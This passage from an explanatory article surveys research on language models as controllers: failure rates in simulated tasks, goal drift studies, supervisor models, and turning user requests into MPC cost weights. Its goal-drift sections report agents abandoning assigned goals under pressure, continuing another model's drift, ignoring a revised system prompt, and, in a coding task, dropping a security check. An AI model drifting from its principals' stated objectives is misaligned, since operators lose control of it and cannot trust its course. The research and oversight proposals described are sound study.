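It is also hard to tell how common the failures were. The researchers found them by reading the logs and chose excerpts as illustrations. They reported no failure rates, but published the raw data so that others could calculate them. The labels on the excerpts allow a rough estimate. The annotated files contain only runs with failures, apparently in reverse order, and one GPT-4o mini excerpt from the two-level task is labelled sheet 9, trial 2. That would mean at least nine of the model's ten runs had some failure, though perhaps a mild one. By the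 same reasoning, Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in at least six of ten growth runs without the hint. With the hint, at least two of its runs and three of GPT-4o mini's had no failures.

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on these tasks. The experiments began at a hackathon in early 2025, and the paper's February 2026 revision still covers only the original two models.

### Why didn't the greenhouse runs collapse?

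The greenhouse runs lasted more than three times as long, about 360 steps, and the two larger models show no sign of a collapse. Qwen-3's average error of 0.098 °C under the heater penalty adds up to about 35 degree-minutes over the run, so the box can't have been a full degree off target for more than about 35 minutes in total. Much larger errors were possible in the simulation, where six hours with the heater at full power and the fan off would have warmed the box by more than 90 °C.

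If copying causes the collapses, it matters how much of the run was in the greenhouse models' context. Østensen and colleagues set the model up as a chat agent that receives messages throughout the run, but they don't specify whether earlier messages stayed in context. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o referred to previous heater settings in their explanations, so the context probably included at least their latest action.

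A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits how much of a run it can use. Mistral's window holds about 8,000 tokens, or 22 for each of 360 steps. That is too few for three readings and a reply with an explanation, so the whole run can't have fit. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o have windows of 128,000 tokens, or about 355 per step, which would probably have been enough.

In the earlier experiments on the physical box, GPT-4o may have received no history. Rasheed and colleagues filled a fixed prompt with the current, target and room temperatures at each decision, and the prompt printed in *Large Language Models for Control* also contains no past actions. Unless the software supplied earlier messages separately, only the version that could look up recorded runs had past actions to copy.

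Even with a full history, the greenhouse may be an easier test. It has one temperature to hold and one actuator to use sparingly, so it is closer to BioBlue's single level than to its pair of levels. The heater can't exceed full power, so a model can't keep raising it the way GPT-4o mini kept raising its additions, and the fan can undo an overshoot. The models also had to write an explanation before choosing an action, and in it they usually compared the temperature with the setpoint.

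The temperature kept climbing in Mistral's run under the fan penalty, which does look like a BioBlue failure. But the length of the run may have had little to do with it, since Mistral had also made mistakes in single test states.

A slower change in the larger models could have gone unnoticed. If Qwen-3 had gradually stopped limiting its use of the heater and removed the extra heat with the fan, its average error might have barely changed. Comparing heater use in the first and last hours, for similar setpoint changes, would reveal this.

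### Goal drift in agents

A related problem in agents is *goal drift*, a tendency to move away from an assigned objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four models the role of portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received news articles and emails that encouraged a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to switch. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other.

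The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. They ran every setting with 20 random seeds.

When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The drift was significantly smaller in every case when the prompt told the model that it had a "one and only goal" and should completely ignore the other objective.

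That remedy does little for someone who wants a balance, because it works by removing the second aim. It's also debatable how much of the drift under the plain prompt was a mistake. A human manager who kept getting complaints from stakeholders might reasonably adjust a little, though a score of 0.93 means abandoning the assigned goal almost entirely.

Arike and colleagues then told agents to pursue the other goal temporarily and return to their main goal once they had met a condition. Even with the forceful prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. In general, agents were better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

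Two further experiments are relevant to the copying explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. In the other, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence, and drift grew with the number of these replies. A history of bad replies therefore seems to cause more drift than length alone. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

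*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-market test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still did.

But most of these models struggled when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. After longer runs with a change of goal, many agents also kept the wrong stocks, even while they invested new money correctly.

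Instructions change partway through a run more often than one model takes over from another. A greenhouse operator, for example, might want to run the heater less only while electricity is expensive. Menon and colleagues tested a similar change by rewriting the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The reasoning version of Claude was also good at switching. The researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change, so a new message might have worked better.

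Inherited drift also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which agents ordered an emergency-room queue by insurance status, under pressure to put the sickest patients first. Most agents that took over a drifted run recovered, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift afterwards. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and each new ordering can fully replace the old one, whereas a trader has to sell existing holdings.

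In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had three models complete 12 programming tasks in random order, ten times per setting. In one setting, the system prompt instructed the agent to make a payment service run fast by skipping a repeated security check, while the code contained comments in favor of security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but violated it in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never violated it, and Grok Code Fast 1 violated it in one run.

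When the prompt demanded the security check and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini showed no comparable drift. The drift therefore depended on which aim the prompt told the agent to sacrifice. Someone who asks an agent to save time at the expense of security may save less time as the run goes on. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the run's length from those of the number of arguments the agent had read, since both increased with each task.

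All of these agents had to choose between two goals, and one action was clearly correct, as Menon and colleagues note about their own tests. These tests show whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal, but not whether it maintains a compromise between two goals. The newest models tested date from late 2025.

A separate supervisor can help keep an agent on course. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained one language model to watch another search for answers and to step in when it went off track. In one example, an agent found the actress it needed with its first search, then ran three more searches about the same film. Across seven sets of questions, the trained supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task, while an untrained one raised it by 1.84. The researchers measured success on the questions,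 so it's unclear whether such a supervisor could preserve a balance between two aims.

Ordinary software could catch failures as plain as BioBlue's, without a second model. It could reject any addition to a level already above its band, or raise an alarm when the same action repeats while the error grows. In a greenhouse, it could do the same when the heater is on and the box is already well above its setpoint. A gradual change in how much error the model accepts to save heat would be harder to catch, because each decision could still look reasonable. To detect that, an operator could present the same few test states at intervals during the run, each time with the history so far, and compare the model's answers with those it gave at the start.

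## What changes when the sentence is translated into a cost function for a conventional controller?

The weights in a written cost function stay the same throughout a long run unless someone changes them. A language model can still handle the user's request by reading the sentence once and turning it into a number, which a conventional controller such as MPC then uses to choose every action.

Suppose MPC runs the greenhouse with the NTNU group's cost, which multiplies the squared temperature error by 10 and at first puts no weight on the heater or fan. A user then writes "use less fan". The language model has to recognise that this means raising the fan weight, and it picks a new value, say 1. Software checks that the value is within an allowed range and may ask a person to approve it. From the next minute, the optimiser adds a penalty of 1 for every minute of fan use in its plan.

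Anyone who knows the physics of the box can calculate the effect in advance. Take the simulated box when it is slightly too warm, with a setpoint of 26 °C and the room at 20 °C. If the controller looks only one minute ahead, it turns the fan on when

$$10\,e^2 > 10\,(e-d)^2 + w_f$$

Here e is the current error, d is how much the fan cools the box in a minute (about 0.25 °C), and w_f is the fan weight. With a weight of 0, the fan comes on when the box is about 0.12 °C too warm. A weight of 1 raises this threshold to about 0.33 °C, and a weight of 2 raises it to about 0.52 °C.

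The same weight has less effect in a controller with a longer planning horizon. The simulated box stays cooler after the fan stops, so over ten minutes the benefit of one minute of cooling is counted ten times. A weight of 1 then delays the fan only until the box is about 0.14 °C too warm. The NTNU optimiser also calculates a fan speed as if any speed were possible, then rounds it to on or off, so a planned speed of 30% leaves the fan off.

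### A stated weight and a stated sentence on the same box

Rasheed and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in *Hybrid Modeling*. They had MPC, GPT-4o and a controller trained by reinforcement learning follow the same changing setpoint in the physical greenhouse, with and without a penalty on actuator use.

| Controller | Form of the penalty | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
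| MPC | Weights of 1 on fan and heater, against 10 on squared error | Close tracking, with frequent switching | Less actuator use; accounts of accuracy differ |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 points per minute of fan, 0.1 per minute of full heat | Close tracking, with the fan on throughout and constant heating | Fan on only for cooling, heater at half power; accounts of accuracy differ |
| GPT-4o | A prompt that asks for less actuator use | Close tracking, with more actuator use than MPC | Considerably less actuator use, no significant loss of accuracy |

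MPC had the lowest average error across all the runs, and reinforcement learning's was slightly higher, while the error of GPT-4o's versions varied widely. The temperature sensor was too imprecise to support strong conclusions from these differences.

The paper's main text and a figure caption contradict each other about the reinforcement-learning controller, as they do about MPC. With the penalty, the controller became noticeably less accurate according to the text, but followed the setpoint closely according to the caption.

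The penalised MPC's heating pattern offers some support for the caption's claim that it struggled. It rarely heated, but when it did, it usually ran the heater at full power, even though a squared penalty favours gentler heating. At the simulated box's heating rate, a controller with these weights that looks one minute ahead would choose full power only when the box is at least 0.65 °C too cold. The pattern therefore hints that the box had become too cold, but only weakly, because looking further ahead would lower that threshold and the real box heats differently.

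All three controllers cut their actuator use, so the sentence had the same kind of effect as the weights. The strength of these effects is hard to compare because the two numerical penalties weighted the fan differently and the prompt contained no figures. Also, the plotted GPT-4o run without a penalty was the best of six versions, while MPC had only one version.

Running MPC with five different fan weights would allow a better comparison, because the five pairs of error and fan use would form a curve. If GPT-4o's penalised run fell on that curve, the nearest weight would show the exchange rate between error and fan use that the sentence had produced. If GPT-4o used more fan than MPC at the same error, some of its fan use would be wasted under any exchange rate.

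The controllers also differ in how easily a user can change the balance. A new weight for MPC or a new sentence for GPT-4o takes effect at the next decision, but the reinforcement-learning controller has to be retrained. Rasheed and colleagues trained separate controllers with and without the penalty, each for 100,000 simulated steps, or about 69 days of operation at one step a minute.

### How much less is "less"?

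"Use less fan" gives a direction but no amount. In *ChatMPC* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii, 2023), an early translation system, the designer fixed the amount in advance. The paper simulates a cleaning robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a vase or a toy. A small language model turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier trained on 20 example sentences uses those numbers to sort the sentence into one of four classes: keep further from the vase, go closer to the vase, and the same two for the toy.

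The class determines whether a parameter γ (gamma) for that object doubles or halves. This parameter belongs to a safety rule, and the cost weights stay the same. The rule limits how quickly the robot may use up its margin h, a measure of how far it is outside a forbidden circle around the object:

$$h_{i+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_i$$

Both parameters start at 0.4, so the robot may use up 40% of its margin in each 0.2-second step. "Separate from the vase" lowers the limit for the vase to 20%, and "You don't have to be so careful about the toy" raises the limit for the toy to 80%. In the simulations, the robot's path moved away from the vase and closer to the toy.

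This method is predictable but crude. Asking the robot to keep slightly further away has the same effect as asking it to keep much further away. The classifier has no class for unrelated sentences, so "go faster" would presumably change how the robot treats the vase or the toy. The updates to γ also have no cap, so a second request to be less careful about the toy would raise it to 1.6. That would make the right-hand side of the rule negative, and the robot could enter the forbidden circle. Miyaoka and colleagues tested only one such request.

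Newer systems let the language model choose the amount. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to set six weights and a target speed for a simulated car's planner, which works much like MPC. The model gives each weight a whole number up to 10, and software rescales the numbers with constants the researchers tuned by hand. The table shows some of the weights it chose and how the car then merged into traffic.

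| Request | Speed weight | Weight against acceleration | Collision weight | Average speed | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3.33 m/s | 0.25 m/s² |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s² |
| "I am running super late, be super fast." | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3.53 m/s | 0.27 m/s² |
| "I am running late." | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3.53 m/s | 0.24 m/s² |
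| "We are very late, please be quick." | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3.52 m/s | 0.28 m/s² |

"Super late" and "late" produced the same target speed and weights, except for a one-point difference in the collision weight. "We are very late, please be quick" had a stronger effect, but it followed "I am running late" in the same conversation, so the repetition may have mattered more than the wording.

The weights changed in sensible directions, but the car's behaviour followed them only loosely. Extra urgency didn't make the car faster, because the surrounding traffic limited its speed. The car accelerated slightly more for the passenger who felt dizzy than for the one who asked for normal driving, even though the weight penalising acceleration was higher. These two rides contradict Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' conclusion that requests for comfort lowered acceleration, but the differences are small and may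 be due to chance.

Pershing, Stone and colleagues, in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, also let the model choose the amount, but an operator has to approve each command. They designed the system for drug manufacturing and tested it on a desktop kit with two heaters and two temperature sensors. The language model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, can change these MPC settings:

- the limits on each heater and the largest change allowed in one step
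- the penalties on heater use and on changes in heater use
- the acceptable temperature band and the penalty for leaving it
- the time constant, which sets how gradually the temperature should approach its target.

The researchers report four scenarios.

| Request | What the model changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make temperature 1 faster and temperature 2 slower | Time constants from 30 to 5 seconds and from 30 to 60 seconds | Temperature 1 rose quickly and overshot by about 3 °C; temperature 2 rose more smoothly |
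| Prevent overshoot | Both time constants from 30 to 60 seconds | No overshoot, but a slower rise |
| Stop heater 2 "jumping around too much" | Penalty on heater changes from 0 to 10, then to 20 after a second request | Smoother heating, but nearly 400 seconds to approach 40 °C |
| Keep temperature 1 at 38–42 °C and heater 1 at 20–70% | The four limits | The heater stayed within its limits; the temperature briefly exceeded 42 °C |

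Only the last request contained numbers. In the other three, the model had to choose the amount, and nothing in "prevent overshoot" favours 60 seconds over 45. For heater 2, the operator saw the effect of the first guess and asked for more. Most people would probably use such a system this way, and they wouldn't have to name a number.

None of the four scenarios includes a request that closely resembles "use the heater as little as possible". Pershing and colleagues conclude that prioritising energy reduced consumption, and the model can raise the penalty on heater use, but none of the reported runs tested this.

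Recent models differ widely in how well they choose numbers for a controller. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on designing controllers for 132 simulated systems, with up to three attempts at each. Success rates ranged from 50.0% for Qwen to 94.8% for GPT. These two differed mainly in how they applied control knowledge, such as choosing how strongly the controller should react to an error. A controller succeeded if it settled close to the target without an extreme overshoot, so the test did not measure whether the numbers matched a user's preferences.

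### When the words change the forecast

Some sentences contain news instead of a preference. "The greenhouse door will be open this afternoon" should change the controller's forecast, not its weights. Wu, Ai and Li (2025), in *InstructMPC*, built a system for such sentences. The language model gives a probability to each of several known scenarios, and the system averages the disturbances that past data associate with them:

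$$\hat{w} = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\, w^s$$

Here c is the sentence, p(s | c) is the probability of scenario s given c, and w^s is the disturbance in that scenario. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to an open door, which cools the box by 0.2 °C a minute, and 30% to a closed one, which doesn't cool it. MPC then plans for the weighted average, 0.14 °C of cooling a minute. The model supplies only the probabilities, so the size of the disturbance comes largely from past data. Because the Q and R weights on error and actuator use stay fixed, the system can't act on "use less fan".

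Wu and colleagues tested InstructMPC on a simulated robot in gusty wind and on a campus battery, using 500 days of real weather data. MPC performed better with forecasts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than without them, and training the model on the actual disturbances improved the results further. But MPC alone assumed no disturbances, so even a rough forecast should have helped.

The paper also proves a limit on *regret*, the extra cost over T steps compared with the best fixed set of predictor parameters chosen in hindsight. Regret grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

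The guarantee has several conditions:

- The plant is linear, some feedback rule can stabilise it, and its disturbances are bounded.
- The cost is quadratic.
- The predictor's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its parameters, which stay within a bounded range, and its gradients are bounded.
- Training uses a loss function designed for this controller, with bounded gradients and shrinking steps.
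- The controller looks further ahead as T grows, in proportion to log T.

The greenhouse doesn't meet these conditions. Its heat balance multiplies the fan's state by the temperature gap, so it isn't linear. The proof also doesn't limit the controller's actions, but a real heater can't go below zero or above full power. The guarantee doesn't cover the battery test either, because the battery is nonlinear and the electricity cost isn't quadratic. A language model's output also isn't a weighted sum of its parameters, and Wu and colleagues treat that condition as an approximation.

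Even where the guarantee holds, it compares the predictor only with the best version of itself. If none of the scenarios resembles what happens, even that version may forecast badly.

### What the visible number gains

After translation, the designer or the language model still has to guess how much error a minute of fan use is worth, but makes that guess once, as a number that people can inspect. An operator can also test how the wording affects that number without running the greenhouse. For example, they could submit "use less fan" and ten paraphrases, 20 times each, and compare the resulting fan weights.

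A visible number helps only if someone looks at it. In the driving system, passengers approve a plain-language description and never see the weights. When the request changed from "I am running late" to "please be quick", the speed weight rose from 7 to 9 and the collision weight fell from 6 to 5, which increased the importance of speed relative to collision risk by more than 50%. When the researchers tested the approval step with similar requests, the passenger read that the car would "still keep an eye on safety", and couldn't have learned the new relative weights from that. The operator of the heater kit does see the numbers, but has to know what effect a movement penalty of 20 will have.

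Once the number is set, the controller's behaviour is also more repeatable. MPC with the same weights, state and forecast makes the same choice each time, apart from any randomness in its optimiser. If the language model misread the request, the mistake stays in the weights until someone corrects it. The translation may vary, though, and neither the driving study nor the heater study reports how much the numbers change when the same sentence is translated repeatedly.

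Limits on actuators are easy to enforce because software can block a command. It could stop the fan after ten minutes in any hour, regardless of what the language model or the optimiser outputs. A temperature limit is harder to enforce because the controller can only influence the temperature. In the heater kit, the controller couldn't turn the heater below its 20% minimum, which may have contributed to the temperature exceeding 42 °C.

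A penalty that the language model can't change may not be enough either. The driving planner always puts a very heavy penalty on paths with a collision probability above a set threshold. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the model a description that included "No immediate collision risk is present", then applied the resulting weights starting before the merge, when another car was in the way. The simulated car crashed. The collision weight was 5, the same as for "drive normally", so a check for unusual values wouldn't have caught the problem.

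Another way to limit the model is to have it choose only from ready-made actions. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues have four trained controllers each propose a heat-pump setting. The language model sees the reward for each proposal, calculated from comfort and electricity cost, and picks one or blends two. If it gives an invalid answer twice in a row, one of the trained controllers takes over. This method earned up to 5.1% more reward than the best single controller, but that comparison doesn't show whether the language model did better than simple software that always picks the proposal with the highest reward.

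### The case for letting the model act directly

Someone has to build a conventional controller before the translated sentence can be used. Rasheed and colleagues note that MPC requires a good model of the system being controlled and expertise in optimisation, while reinforcement learning requires long training and a carefully designed reward. GPT-4o needed no training on the greenhouse and little specialist knowledge. This advantage is largest for the version that worked from the prompt alone, because the versions with forecasting tools also needed a model of the greenhouse.

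Direct control can also respond to requests that nobody anticipated. A user might write, "The leaves are wet, so keep the air moving until they dry." The NTNU cost function has no term for wet leaves, so a translator that can only set its three weights can't properly express the request. A language model in direct control could turn the fan on and raise the heat to compensate, though it might do this badly.

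Model predictive control (MPC) can take new weights at any step, so the language model's ability to change aims at any step is a smaller advantage than it seems. Direct control by the language model works better when the new aim doesn't fit the existing cost function, or when the balance between objectives should depend on circumstances that are easier to describe than to measure.

A language model that translates each new request into a cost function interprets it only once, whereas a model in direct control can misread it at every step. Translation also allows faster control, since the driving planner updates its plan every tenth of a second, which would be difficult for a large language model to match.

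Direct control by the language model therefore makes most sense for a slow system that nobody has modeled and where mistakes do little harm, such as a hobby greenhouse. The owner could start with direct control, set hard limits on the heater, and record the temperatures and settings. The NTNU group fitted the linear model for its MPC to about 53 hours of such recordings, so a few days of varied operation might provide enough data to switch later to translating the sentence into a cost function.
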